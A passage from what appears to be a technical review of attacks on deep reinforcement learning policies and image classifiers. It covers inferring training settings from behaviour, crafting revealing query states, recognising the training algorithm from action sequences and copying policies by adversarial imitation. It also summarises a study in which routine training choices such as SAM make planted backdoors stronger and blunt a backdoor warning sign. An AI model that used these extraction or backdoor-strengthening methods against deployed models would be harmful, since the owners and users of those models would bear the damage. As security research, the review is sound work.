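Finally, experiments usually contain equal numbers of policies with each value, while real developers favour defaults. Suppose that 80% of developers use a discount factor of 0.99, 10% use 0.98 and 10% use 0.9. A classifier is right 90% of the time for each true value and divides its errors evenly between the other two. Out of 1,000 targets, it labels 135 as 0.98, but 40 of those really used 0.99 and 5 used 0.9. A third of its 0.98 labels are wrong, despite its 90% accuracy. An attacker who ignored the policy's behaviour and always guessed 0.99 would be right 80% of the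 time.

### How much seeds obscure

Seed variation may limit the attack more than anything else. Most of the evidence on it comes from studies of hyper-parameter tuning, which measure return. An attacker sees much more than the return, so these studies provide only indirect evidence about the attack.

*Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026) gives an example in which variation between seeds hides the effect of the learning rate. The researchers trained policies that choose doses in early drug trials, using learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.00003 with five seeds each. Runs at the higher rate generally levelled off after 500 to 1,000 iterations, and runs at the lower rate after 1,500 to 2,000. After that, neither rate was clearly better. At the higher rate alone, the measure of correct dose selection ranged from about 0.538 to 0.581 across seeds, a spread larger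 than the test's estimated sampling error. An observer would have had a fair chance of telling the two rates apart by performance at iteration 1,000, but little evidence to use once training had finished. This matches the theory's prediction that the effects of optimisation settings fade as training converges.

Training with the same settings but different seeds can also produce two distinct kinds of policy. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and another algorithm, SAC, on 59 control tasks, with 100 seeds per task and all other settings fixed. For about two thirds of the results, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that scores were normally distributed. Some distributions were lopsided and some had two peaks. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of the PPO runs failed.

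An attack classifier could easily mistake an unlucky seed of this kind for a bad learning rate. But owners do not deploy policies that failed, and many probably train several and keep the best. The attacker should select the reference policies in the same way, or the classifier will learn from behaviour that no deployed policy shows. This selection may also make the attack easier. Eimer and colleagues found that seeds differed most in configurations that performed moderately well, and less in the very best and worst, so a well-tuned target is likely to be more typical of its settings than a mediocre one.

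The attacker may need more than five seeds per configuration, because the classifier has to learn the full range of behaviour that a configuration can produce. If 30% of runs fail, the chance of seeing no failures is 17% with five seeds and below 0.1% with 20. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, compares results from 3 and 20 seeds and finds little gain beyond five on most tasks, but this finding is about the precision of the average score. *CRAX* also warns that a small number of seeds can make the variance look smaller than it is.

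Some settings may affect the spread of results more than their average. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) compares two PPO set-ups that differed only in the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. One used Adam and the other a variant called RAdam. Each trained on 80 control problems with known optimal results. The variance in how far the policies fell short of those results was 2.59 times as large for one optimiser as for the other (p ≈ 0.00002).

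That is strong statistical evidence from 160 policies, but it would be little help in identifying the optimiser behind a single policy. If the shortfalls under the two optimisers followed bell curves with the same average and this ratio of variances, an attacker who knew both curves and saw one policy's shortfall could name the right optimiser about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Tanaka and Mahmood found a similar effect for layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. It narrowed the variation between PPO runs and left SAC's mostly unchanged. An attacker with one deployed policy can't measure the spread in either case, because the policy is a single draw from its distribution.

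Seeds do not always matter this much. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) studied agents that learn to reach goals from a fixed dataset. Averaged over configurations, the variance of the success rate between seeds was between 0.0012 and 0.0056, a standard deviation of about 3 to 7 percentage points. It concluded that seeds do not explain the main differences between algorithms in how widely their good settings are spread. A fixed dataset removes one source of variation, because a lucky or unlucky early episode cannot change which data the agent sees later. Hyper-parameter inference might therefore work better against policies trained this way, though the study did not test this.

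The evidence from return can understate what an attacker can infer, because the classifier in the example uses 200 responses rather than a single score. If Du and colleagues tested HyperInfer on unseen training runs, an accuracy above 90% means that some patterns in PPO's behaviour on CartPole hold across seeds. However, CartPole is a small problem, and runs may differ more on harder tasks.

### Which settings matter, and on which task

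An attacker will have more success with settings that strongly affect behaviour. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) calculates each hyper-parameter's share of the total effect on performance. The measure is a rank correlation: if ρₕ is the correlation for hyper-parameter h, its share is

sₕ = |ρₕ| / Σ |ρⱼ|,

where the sum runs over all the hyper-parameters. With correlations of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1, for example, the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. Across 54 Atari environments, the learning rate had the largest share for every algorithm. In 57 continuous-control environments the picture was less uniform. For one algorithm, ACT, the learning rate came first overall, but the action horizon dominated in several environments.

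Eimer and colleagues also found that, for PPO, one or two settings accounted for most of the effect in each environment. These settings differed between environments: the learning rate on Acrobot, the clip range on Pendulum, and on MiniGrid a setting that controls how PPO estimates advantages. The clip range may therefore leave little trace in a policy's behaviour on one task even if an attack can recover it on another, and high accuracy for PPO on CartPole is weak evidence of which settings could be inferred in other environments.

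A setting can matter on two tasks but affect them differently. Obando-Ceron and colleagues varied 12 hyper-parameters for two agents related to DQN on 26 Atari games, with five seeds per value and about 108,000 runs in total. To measure consistency, they ranked the values of each hyper-parameter by final performance in each game. For each value, they took the difference between its highest and lowest rank across games and divided it by the number of values minus one. The average over all values is the score, which is 0 when the ranking is the same in every game. If three batch sizes rank 1, 2, 3 in one game and 3, 2, 1 in another, the differences are 2, 0 and 2, and the score is 0.67.

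The rankings were mostly the same for both algorithms, although every score was below 0.5 for one of them. They changed most between games. For batch size, the order could reverse completely, as it did between Kangaroo and Gopher. An attack classifier that learned on one of these games to associate strong play with a certain batch size would give the wrong answer on the other.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues also compared runs of 100,000 agent steps with runs of 40 million frames, and found that the best settings for the short runs were mostly not the best for the long ones. The ranking changed for values of Adam's ε, a small constant meant only to prevent numerical errors. Reference policies therefore need to come from the target's own task and from training runs of similar length. The attacker often knows the task but rarely the length, so the reference policies need to cover a range of training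 lengths.

Hyper-parameters that can be tuned separately can still be hard to infer separately. Eimer and colleagues found almost no complex interactions between hyper-parameters on Pendulum and Acrobot, while Du and colleagues call the effects intertwined in the HyperInfer abstract. These claims seem to conflict, but both can be true because tuning works from settings to performance, while inference works back from behaviour to settings. Suppose that lowering the learning rate reduces return by 50 points and shrinking the network also reduces it by 50, regardless of the other setting. A developer can tune each one separately, but an attacker who sees a policy that falls 50 points short cannot tell from the score which of the two is responsible. To separate them, the attacker needs states in which a low learning rate and a small network lead to different actions.

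### Training choices and vulnerability to backdoors

According to the HyperInfer abstract, Du and colleagues also explored how knowing the settings can help with more sophisticated attacks, but the abstract does not name any. An attacker might use the settings to train a closer stand-in for the target, or look for training choices that make a policy easier to attack.

There is good evidence that training choices can have this effect. *Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), published at the machine learning conference ICML, examined backdoors, which are hidden responses that an attacker trains into a policy. The policy behaves normally until a certain trigger appears in the environment, and then takes the attacker's chosen action. Linkang Du and Shouling Ji, two of HyperInfer's authors, also worked on this study.

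Ma and colleagues studied seven techniques that developers use to keep a network able to learn during long training. For example, weight decay penalises large weights, weight clipping caps them, and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) steers training towards weights that can change slightly without much increase in the loss. The main experiment tested each technique, and a baseline with none of them, on 47 backdoor tasks with four attack methods, two stages of attack and three seeds, which makes 9,024 cases. Another 5,640 cases tested five combinations of techniques, for a total of 14,664.

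When the attacker planted the backdoor during the original training, the techniques made little difference to its success. The largest change was a drop of 8.84% with layer normalisation. The techniques mattered more when the attacker further trained a finished policy. In that case, weight clipping reduced the attack success rate by 17.46% on average, but it also reduced performance on the normal task by 20.19%. SAM was the only technique that clearly helped the attacker. On three robotic tasks, it raised the success rate from 0.178 to 0.326 and normal performance from 0.745 to 0.814.

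Ma and colleagues explain this by how a network stores a backdoor. The hidden response tends to depend on a few large weights, so clipping those weights damages it. SAM strengthens the updates that build the backdoor and leads to weights that can change slightly without destroying it. Combining SAM with other techniques can strengthen the effect, and the most effective combination reached a success rate of 0.418, although several of those techniques weaken backdoors on their own.

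The success rates varied widely. The baseline rate of 0.178 had a reported spread of 0.157, and each case had only three seeds. Still, the study shows that choices a developer might consider routine can make a backdoor roughly twice as effective in some settings.

It does not test whether an attacker gains anything by inferring those choices, and its design suggests that the gain may be small. The techniques had their largest effects when the attacker downloaded a released policy, trained a backdoor into it and republished it. Such an attacker already has the weights and controls the additional training. Ma and colleagues propose a recipe for choosing techniques that strengthen the backdoor, which an attacker can follow without knowing which techniques the original developer used.

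Inference might be more useful to someone checking a policy for backdoors. Ma and colleagues found that a backdoor usually makes the loss rise unusually steeply when the weights change, and suggest using this as a warning sign. SAM reduced that steepness by about 98% on average. Low steepness would therefore be much weaker evidence that a policy has no backdoor if the publisher had trained it with SAM. An inspector who could infer the use of SAM from the policy's behaviour would know not to rely on this test.

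## Experiments on choosing revealing states

### What makes a state revealing

Ordinary play reveals little about a policy's settings, because competent policies choose the same action in most of the states they visit. When the pole in CartPole is falling fast to the right, every policy that can balance it pushes right, whatever learning rate it was trained with. *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior* (2026), which tests whether a learned summary of behaviour can identify the policy that produced it, reports a similar difficulty with chess games from the website Lichess. Players are hard to tell apart by their moves because openings repeat and many positions are nearly equivalent.

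An attacker can use reference policies to estimate how revealing a state is before sending the target a single query. Take two equally likely configurations, A and B, and policies that always choose their most likely action. Let p be the share of A's policies, across seeds, that push left in a given state, and q the share of B's. Seeing the target's action in that state provides, on average,

h((p + q)/2) − (h(p) + h(q))/2 bits,

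where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) measures how uncertain a left-or-right choice is. One bit would settle whether the target is an A or a B.

If 90% of configuration A's policies go left and 10% of configuration B's do, the action gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the configuration. If 95% go left under both configurations, it gives none. If the shares are 99% and 97%, which may be closer to ordinary play, it gives 0.004 bits, about 1/140 as much as in the first case.

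In a good probing state, policies trained with different configurations act differently, while policies that differ only in their seed act alike. Disagreement between policies is not enough to identify such a state. If half of the policies trained with configuration A go left, and so do half of those trained with configuration B, two policies picked at random will disagree about half the time, but the action carries no information about the configuration because it depends only on the seed.

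Information from several states can overlap, because all the responses come from one policy. Suppose the attacker has three states with the 90% and 10% split. Adding their information gives 1.59 bits, more than the one bit there is to learn. If seeds affected each state independently, a majority vote over the three would identify the configuration 97% of the time, up from 90% with one state. But a network usually responds similarly to similar states, and an unusual training run may behave like the other configuration everywhere. If the same 10% of policies mislead the attacker in all three states, accuracy stays at 90%. An attacker who wrongly assumed independence would see three pushes to the left and put the odds of A at 729 to 1, when they are 9 to 1. A weaker state that correctly identifies some of these misleading policies can therefore be more useful than another strong state.

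CartPole's state has only four numbers, so an attacker could search for probing states by brute force. Twenty values of each number give 160,000 states. Running 40 reference policies on all of them, 20 per configuration, takes 6.4 million evaluations of a small network and no queries to the target. However, some states will appear to distinguish the configurations by chance. Suppose the configuration has no effect in any state and every policy is equally likely to go left or right. On average, about 137 of the 160,000 states will still have at least 15 of 20 policies going left under one configuration and at most 5 of 20 under the other. The attacker therefore needs to pick states using policies trained with some seeds and check them on policies trained with others.

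HyperInfer generates its own states to "provoke divergent responses" from policies. The abstract of *Revealing the Risk of Hyper-parameter Leakage in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* does not explain how its two methods work, so it is unclear how they distinguish differences between configurations from differences between seeds. The attack's high accuracy on CartPole suggests that the generated states are informative there, but does not alone show how much more informative they are than ordinary states.

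### Fixed and crafted queries to image classifiers

*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper on image classifiers, did compare ordinary queries with crafted ones. Oh and colleagues trained 10,000 networks to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of such images, and varied the architecture, training settings, training data and seed. Training took about five minutes per network and 40 days of processor time in all. Oh and colleagues discarded networks with an accuracy below 98%, as a developer would. They then combined some of the remaining networks that differed only in seed into ensembles, which brought the total to 11,282 models.

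They used 5,000 of these as reference models and another 1,000 as targets. The attack had to predict 12 attributes of each target. Eight concerned its architecture, such as the number of layers, two concerned its training data, and the other two were the batch size and the optimisation algorithm. Every model had the same learning rate and made 100 passes over its data, so the study does not show whether queries can reveal a learning rate or the length of training.

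Oh and colleagues compared three ways of querying:

- **Fixed queries.** The attacker submits the same 100 ordinary digit images to every model and trains a classifier to predict the attributes from the outputs.
- **A crafted query.** The attacker adjusts the pixels of one image until the reference models' answers depend on a chosen attribute. For example, networks with max pooling (a step that keeps only the largest value in each small patch) label the image a 1, and networks without it label it a 0. The attacker reads the attribute directly from the target's answer. Each attribute needs its own image.
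- **Both together.** The attacker adjusts 100 images and trains the classifier on the outputs, so that the queries and their interpretation improve together.

The gradients needed to adjust the pixels come from the reference models, whose weights the attacker has, so the target only has to return its usual output. The table shows the percentage of predictions that were right.

| Queries | Output the attacker sees | Average of 12 attributes | Optimisation algorithm | Batch size | Max pooling |
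|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (chance) | none | 34.9 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| 100 fixed images | top label | 39.5 | 36.1 | 35.3 | 58.8 |
| 1 crafted image per attribute | top label | 52.7 | 45.7 | 37.0 | 94.8 |
| 100 fixed images | probabilities of all digits | 73.4 | 71.8 | 50.4 | 94.9 |
| 100 crafted images | scores of all digits | 80.1 | 79.3 | 54.3 | 99.5 |

The attacker learned very little from the top labels of 100 ordinary images, because accurate classifiers mostly give the same correct label, just as competent policies mostly choose the same action. When the attacker saw the least likely digit instead, its average accuracy rose to 54.4%, because accurate classifiers can differ on which digit is least likely. This would not help with CartPole, which has only two actions, so the most likely action already determines the least likely one.

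Crafting images helped a lot when the attacker could see only labels. One crafted image per attribute did better on average than 100 ordinary images. Most of the gain was in predicting architecture, and predictions of batch size stayed close to chance. When the attacker could see full outputs, crafting added less, 6.7 percentage points on average and about 4 for batch size. If policies behave in the same way, well-chosen states will matter most against a target that returns only actions, but they may still reveal little about some optimisation settings.

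The random division into reference models and targets may have made the task easier, because it could place an ensemble in one group and one of its members in the other. Oh and colleagues also ran harder tests in which the two groups differed systematically. They scored only the attributes that did not define the split, and rescaled accuracy so that 0% means chance and 100% means the accuracy on targets similar to the reference models. When the reference models had two or three convolutional layers and the targets had four, the combined method scored 92.0% and fixed queries scored 87.5%. When the targets used an optimisation algorithm and a batch size that no reference model had used, the scores fell to 70.0% and 64.2%. The crafted images therefore did not work only because of quirks of the reference models.

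In a second experiment, Oh and colleagues used 19 public classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The classifiers belonged to five families of architecture. The attack used 100 ordinary images and identified the family of an unseen classifier 90.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

Knowing the family also helped with another attack, which makes small changes to an image so that a classifier mislabels it. The classifiers already mislabelled 28% to 38% of unaltered photographs. The error rate rose to 82.2% when the changes were designed against a mixture of families, 85.7% when they were designed against the inferred family, and 86.2% when they were designed against the true family. Inferring the family was therefore almost as useful as knowing it, but both improved only slightly on using the mixture. With full knowledge of the target, the error rate was 100%.

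### When the training data are unknown

Oh and colleagues' attacker trained the reference models on the same kind of images as the target. To test whether this matters, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DREAM*, trained reference models on cartoons and used the earlier method to infer other models' attributes. Its accuracy was about 80% when the target had also learned from cartoons, but only about 40%, close to chance, when the target had learned from photographs or sketches.

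DREAM tries to fix this by training reference models on several kinds of images. A generator network turns each model's outputs into a shorter list of numbers, and discriminator networks are trained to identify from that list which kind of images the model learned from. The generator is trained until the discriminators can no longer do this, while keeping the information that predicts the model's attributes. An attack classifier that uses these lists should then also work on a target with unfamiliar training data.

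In tests on photographs, cartoons and sketches, Li and colleagues left out one kind of image at a time and used models trained on it as targets. DREAM's accuracy, averaged over nine attributes, was 48.7% to 52.4%, compared with 39.8% by chance. An adapted version of the earlier method, also trained on several kinds of images, reached 43.3% to 47.5%. For batch size, DREAM was right 44% to 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On four collections of handwritten digits, its average accuracy was 48.0% to 56.9%. On vision transformers, a newer type of image network, it was 47.2%, compared with 27.9% by chance.

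DREAM is a clear improvement over the earlier method, but it still lacks most of the advantage of knowing the training data. Li and colleagues estimate that 13,000 models require 45 days of processor time, and accuracy did not consistently improve as the number of reference models per kind of image grew from 1,000 to 5,000. They used ordinary images as queries, so their results do not show whether crafted queries would help more.

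In reinforcement learning, the environment has much the same role as the image collection here, because it determines the data the agent learns from. An attacker can train reference policies in the public CartPole environment, but one without access to a company's private simulator would be closer to the situation DREAM addresses. The problem may be worse for policies, because Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that the ranking of batch sizes can reverse from one Atari game to another.

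Li and colleagues also measured how much the inferred attributes help an attacker copy a model. They used an existing extraction method to copy a digit classifier that was 86.4% accurate. The copy was 45.9% accurate with a random architecture, 62.8% with the architecture DREAM inferred and 68.5% with the true one. This gain is much larger than in Oh and colleagues' attack, but it comes from knowing the architecture, so it does not show that knowing a learning rate or batch size would help as much.

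Some attacks may not need the training settings. Membership inference attacks that use a model's confidence scores often rely on reference models trained with the target's hyper-parameters. *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (Pradhan, Jälkö and colleagues, 2025) shows that the attacker does not need to know these hyper-parameters in transfer learning, where a developer adapts an existing model to a new task.

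### How few states can describe a policy

Reinforcement learning researchers have developed probing states for a different purpose, predicting how well a policy will perform without running it. In *Policy Evaluation Networks*, Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020) feed a set of states to a policy and join its outputs into one list, which they call a fingerprint. They then train a second network to predict the policy's return from this fingerprint. They consider using random numbers or states sampled from the environment as probing states, but choose to learn them instead. The states start as random noise, and training adjusts them along with the second network's weights to make its predictions more accurate.

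A linear policy shows why a few states might be enough. Suppose a CartPole policy multiplies each of the four state numbers by a weight and outputs the sum as the force of its push. Its outputs in four suitable states give four equations that can be solved for the weights, and the weights determine its output in every other state. If the policy returned only left or right, each response would narrow the possible weights without determining them. A deep network has far more weights, and a handful of outputs cannot determine them.

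Different weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the list of weights but not the policy's actions. *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (2022) points out that a fingerprint ignores such differences. They would only be noise to someone comparing policies.

*General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) used learned probing states to train policies for simulated robots, including a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. The main experiments used 200 probing states to represent a policy network with about 70,000 weights. Each swimmer action consists of two numbers, so the swimmer's actions in those states gave a fingerprint of 400 numbers. With five states, the trained swimmer reached a return of 314 and the hopper 2,790, compared with 349 and 2,969 with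 200 states. The walker needed at least 50 states for a return above 2,000.

Faccio and colleagues then took three of the swimmer's five learned states and recorded an optimal policy's actions in them. They trained a randomly initialised network to reproduce only those three actions. The new network achieved a return of 355, compared with 364 for the original policy. One of the three states was never close to any state the swimmer passed through, but it still mattered because training on it led the network to choose positive actions whenever the swimmer was far from the other two. The same procedure with five states produced a hopper policy with a return of 2,200, compared with 2,450 for the policy it imitated.

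An attacker who already had the right states could therefore copy a good swimmer with three queries. But to find those states, Faccio and colleagues first trained for two million time steps in the environment and then selected the three by hand. Equal returns also don't show that the copy chooses the same actions as the original, and hyper-parameter inference may depend on small differences in action.

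Testing a policy in states learned to predict return may even be a poor way to infer its settings. In one of the hopper's learned states, the robot falls immediately if it does nothing, but survives longer after a single action from a good policy. A policy's action there helps to tell a good hopper from a bad one. But if every competent policy has to react in much the same way, the action reveals little about which learning rate produced a good hopper. An attacker would need to learn the states from reference policies labelled with their settings, much as Oh and colleagues did with images.

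Later work has extended these methods, still mainly to find states that matter for performance. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) looks through recordings of an agent for such states, including the moments around picking up a key or opening a door. On the Atari game Pong, it tests its method on policies with new seeds, a different length of training or a wider network. These policies may all act alike in a state that is critical for all of them. *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024) applies fingerprints to networks that output action values, such as DQNs. That would help a researcher compare DQNs, but a closed-box attacker normally sees only which action has the highest value.

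### Limits on choosing states

Two of the five states used to copy the hopper do not correspond to any valid state of the robot, so an attacker can use them only if the policy accepts arbitrary inputs. Someone with access to the physical robot would have to bring it into each state, matching velocities as well as positions. With a cart and pole, they would have to release the pole so that it passes a certain angle at a certain speed while the cart is also moving at the right speed.

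A policy's response to an impossible state can also reflect its random seed rather than its training settings. Faccio and colleagues found that a bug in their simulator set all 84 contact-force values in a four-legged robot's state to zero. Ordinary gradient training never changes the weights attached to an input that is always zero. If an attacker submitted a state with non-zero forces, the policy's action would therefore depend partly on the random starting weights, which are determined by the seed. Weight decay is an exception because it shrinks these weights too, so it might leave a trace.

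An attacker who controls only the starting conditions can avoid impossible states. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents REACT, which uses evolutionary search to find starting states that lead a policy into unusual situations. The resulting trajectories covered more of the environment and revealed traits that were not apparent from the standard starting states. REACT is meant to help people understand a single policy, so its search rewards varied and informative behaviour. An attacker could use the same search but reward differences between configurations instead.

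A passive observer cannot choose states, but they can give more weight to the most revealing states that occur, wait for a disturbance to push the system into unfamiliar ones, or try to predict how the policy would act in states they have not observed. *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior* takes the last approach by fitting a function from states to actions for each policy. In tests on artificial policies, this method was the best of those compared at recognising the same policies in states outside the range it had learned from. The tests did not measure whether it could infer how the policies were trained. Passive access is enough for some other purposes. Inkawhich and colleagues showed that an eavesdropper can train a stand-in from intercepted signals and use it to disrupt the target.

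The choice of queries also affects the risk of being caught. Oh and colleagues note that crafted images extract more information but are easier to detect because they don't look like normal inputs. In their main experiment, an attacker who sent only ordinary images was 6.7 percentage points less accurate. They suggest searching for the best queries among natural images, which could make an attack effective and hard to detect. A similar attack on CartPole would use only states that the pole could plausibly reach after a strong push.

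## Experiments that identify the algorithm and copy the policy

### Recognising an algorithm by its actions

An attacker who wants to train useful reference policies first needs to know which algorithm the developer used. In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, Chen, Guo and colleagues tried to infer this from the target's actions alone. Their attacker can run the target in its normal environment and record its actions, but cannot submit chosen states or see action probabilities.

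The five candidate families of algorithm were DQN and four actor-critic methods (PPO, A2C, ACER and ACKTR), which train one network to choose actions and a second to estimate how good those choices are. For each family, Chen and colleagues kept 50 reference policies that scored above a threshold. All used the default settings in OpenAI Baselines, a public collection of implementations. The experiment covered CartPole and the Atari game Pong.

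Each policy supplied 50 action sequences, for a total of 12,500 per environment. Each sequence was 200 steps long, which is a whole episode in the version of CartPole used. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one action at a time and keeps a memory of earlier ones, was trained to identify the family. Its input did not include the states, so on CartPole it received only 200 choices of left or right.

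The classifier identified the algorithm correctly 82.4% of the time on CartPole, compared with 20% by chance. PPO was the easiest family to recognise, at 99%, and ACER the hardest, at 54%. An ordinary network without memory averaged 60%, and two older methods, a support vector machine and a random forest, averaged about 45%. This gap suggests that much of the information is in the order of the actions. Accuracy was higher on Pong, where the classifier recognised every DQN sequence. Chen and colleagues attribute this to Pong having six possible actions instead of two.

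They attribute DQN's high scores to its being the only one of the five that learns action values and derives its policy from them. The classifier may also have used a more superficial cue, since a DQN policy always takes the action with the highest value, while the PPO and A2C policies in these experiments drew their actions at random from their probabilities. An owner could remove that cue by deploying a PPO policy that always takes its most likely action. The cue can't be the whole explanation, though, because the classifier also distinguished PPO from A2C most of the time.

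Chen and colleagues used an explanation tool to find the action that most influenced the classifier in each of 200 Pong sequences. Near the start of the sequence, this was typically a move up for A2C, a move down for ACKTR, and staying still for DQN. For PPO it was typically a move down at almost any point. The paddle can often move without affecting the score before the ball arrives, so these may be choices between equally good actions. But the 200 sequences came from the classifier's training data, so some of the patterns may be specific to the policies in that data.

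### Algorithms or default settings?

Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of the sequences to training and 20% to testing. A typical policy therefore had about 40 sequences in the training data and 10 in the test data, so the classifier could have learned to recognise individual policies instead of algorithms. It clearly did not do this reliably, or it would have scored far more than 54% on ACER. Still, the 82.4% does not measure accuracy on training runs the classifier had never seen.

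Each family also had only one configuration. If the default settings for PPO produce steadier policies than those for A2C, a classifier can separate the two by steadiness without learning anything about the algorithms themselves. It might then mislabel an A2C policy whose developer had chosen other settings.

Chen and colleagues also trained new target policies with one setting changed and tested the classifier on them. The classifier had been trained only on policies with default settings. The table shows its accuracy on CartPole in percent.

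| Change to the targets | PPO | DQN | A2C | ACKTR | ACER | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (default settings) | 99 | 95 | 82 | 82 | 54 | 82.4 |
| Learning rate 50% higher | 98 | 80 | 73 | 86 | 58 | 79 |
| Learning rate 20% lower | 91 | 72 | 86 | 91 | 52 | 78.4 |
| Twice the training steps | 83 | 88 | 71 | 87 | 71 | 80 |
| One more layer | 65 | 96 | 72 | 66 | 59 | 71.6 |

These targets came from new training runs, so the classifier could not have memorised them. Even so, average accuracy fell only two to four points when the learning rate or the length of training changed. The random split therefore probably did not inflate the main result much, although testing new runs with the default settings would have been a cleaner check.

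It is less clear whether the classifier recognises algorithms or just their default settings. The experiments made only small changes to the learning rate, whereas developers may choose values ten times higher or lower. They also changed only one setting at a time, and never varied the discount factor, entropy coefficient, clip range or batch size. Even so, adding a single layer cut accuracy on PPO from 99% to 65%.

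The classifier still recognised 96% of DQN targets when they had two hidden layers, like all the other policies. DQN policies had only one by default, so this result shows that the classifier was not simply detecting a smaller network.

Some of the figures may be noisy. Accuracy on ACER rose by 17 points with longer training, and the paper doesn't report how many targets each figure is based on. A stronger experiment would train every family over the same wide range of settings and test on new runs, so that the settings could not reveal the algorithm.

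The table is also weak evidence that learning rates are hard to infer. If raising the learning rate by half barely affects the classifier, then on CartPole a change of that size alters the order of actions much less than the choice of algorithm does.

### Copying by adversarial imitation

After identifying a candidate algorithm, Chen and colleagues copied the target by imitation learning, which trains a policy on recordings of another agent. The simplest version trains a network to predict the target's action in each recorded state. But a few wrong actions can take the copy into states the target never visited, where it has no example to follow.

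They instead used generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. It involves two networks. The generator is the copy itself, which acts in the environment. The discriminator looks at pairs of a state and an action, some from the copy and some from the target, and estimates the probability D(s, a) that a pair came from the copy. Training adjusts the discriminator to minimise

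−E_copy[log D(s, a)] − E_target[log(1 − D(s, a))],

where E_copy and E_target are averages over the pairs from each policy. The copy earns a reward for pairs that the discriminator attributes to the target, and an ordinary algorithm such as PPO trains it on that reward. The two networks take turns to improve.

Suppose both policies visit a certain CartPole state equally often, and the target pushes left there 80% of the time but the copy only 40%. For a push to the left, the best possible discriminator outputs a probability D of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or one third, that the push came from the copy. For a push to the right, D is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or three quarters. Pushing left therefore gets a higher reward, and the copy learns to do it more often. Once both policies push left 80% of the time, D is one half for either action, so both actions get the same reward and the copy stops changing.

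The overall aim is to find the copy that minimises

d_JS(ρ_copy, ρ_target) − R.

Here ρ is the distribution of state-action pairs that a policy produces, and R is a regularisation term. The Jensen-Shannon divergence d_JS measures how different two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. Because ρ includes states as well as actions, a copy that drifts from the target's usual states loses reward, even if no recording covers the states it reaches. The attacker doesn't need the developer's reward function, but does need an environment in which to train the copy.

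Chen and colleagues also give a theorem that links imitation to extraction. If the copy's actions differ from the target's at some number of steps, their returns differ by at most the largest reward available on that many steps. In CartPole, three different actions would then change the return by at most 3 points. However, the proof compares the two policies on the same sequence of states. In a real episode, a different push leads to different states, and one bad push with the pole near its limit can end the episode and lose the reward from every remaining step.

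The experiments ran GAIL 30 times on CartPole, using either PPO or DQN to train the copy. A copy trained with the target's algorithm had a good chance of reaching a similar return, while one trained with the wrong algorithm rarely did. Even with the right algorithm, a copy could fail. In one example where both target and copy used PPO, the first attempt fell short and the next matched the target's return. The attack repeats the process until a copy is good enough, so the reported "100%" accuracy is the result of the best attempt.

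It is unclear why guessing the wrong algorithm hurt the copies so much. Chen and colleagues' theorem assumes that the attacker searches the same class of policies as the developer, and they take this to mean using the same algorithm. A difference in policy class explains some failures to match the target's actions. For example, a DQN copy always takes its highest-valued action, so it cannot reproduce a PPO policy that pushes left 70% of the time in some state. But they also show a PPO copy of an ACER target that never reached the target's return. Both algorithms train networks that output action probabilities, and by default the two networks had the same number of layers and units, so the PPO copy could in principle have represented the target exactly. Training may have gone badly for that pair. The experiment covered few pairs, all on one small task, so it does not establish that copying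 generally requires the right algorithm.

Identifying the algorithm first may not be worthwhile for an attacker with a single target. The classifier needed 250 reference policies for each environment. An attacker who can measure a copy's return could instead try all five algorithms and keep the best result. Six attempts with each would take 30 imitation runs, and Chen and colleagues say that one run takes about as many resources as training a policy from scratch. The classifier is more useful if the attacker reuses it on many targets, or wants to know the algorithm for reasons other than copying the policy, such as inferring hyper-parameters.

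### Matching the return and matching the actions

A copied policy can earn the same return as the original but act differently. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's outputs, attributes such mismatches between extracted models and their originals to differences in how the two generalise.

To measure agreement, Chen and colleagues gave the target policy and its copy the same states, drew 100 actions from each and calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets. For PPO, the divergence was below 0.05 in 97% of states, about the same result as when they compared two samples from the target. The DQN copy was also very close to its target.

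The threshold of 0.05 is fairly loose. In a state where the target pushes left 50% of the time, a copy that pushes left 65% of the time would still pass. That difference hardly matters if the goal is a working controller, but it could matter for inferring a learning rate, because policies trained with different learning rates may differ by only that much.

They also compared the target with another policy trained from scratch by the same algorithm. This policy often diverged from the target much more than the copy did. This is more direct evidence about seeds than the studies of return provide, because it shows that two competent CartPole policies from the same algorithm can choose quite different actions in the same states.

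High agreement in ordinary states does not extend to states the target never visits. Chen and colleagues copied policies that contained a watermark, a hidden response to a few artificial states. The copies performed as well as the originals in normal play but did not reproduce the response. An attacker therefore cannot use a copy to learn how the target would act in unusual probing states.

*SoK* mentions work that tests agreement on points spread evenly over all possible inputs as well as on typical inputs. This test would be easy to run on CartPole policies. The review also recommends reporting how agreement grows with the number of queries, because the final figure alone may not show whether an attack needed ten queries or millions.

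### Using a copy to attack the original

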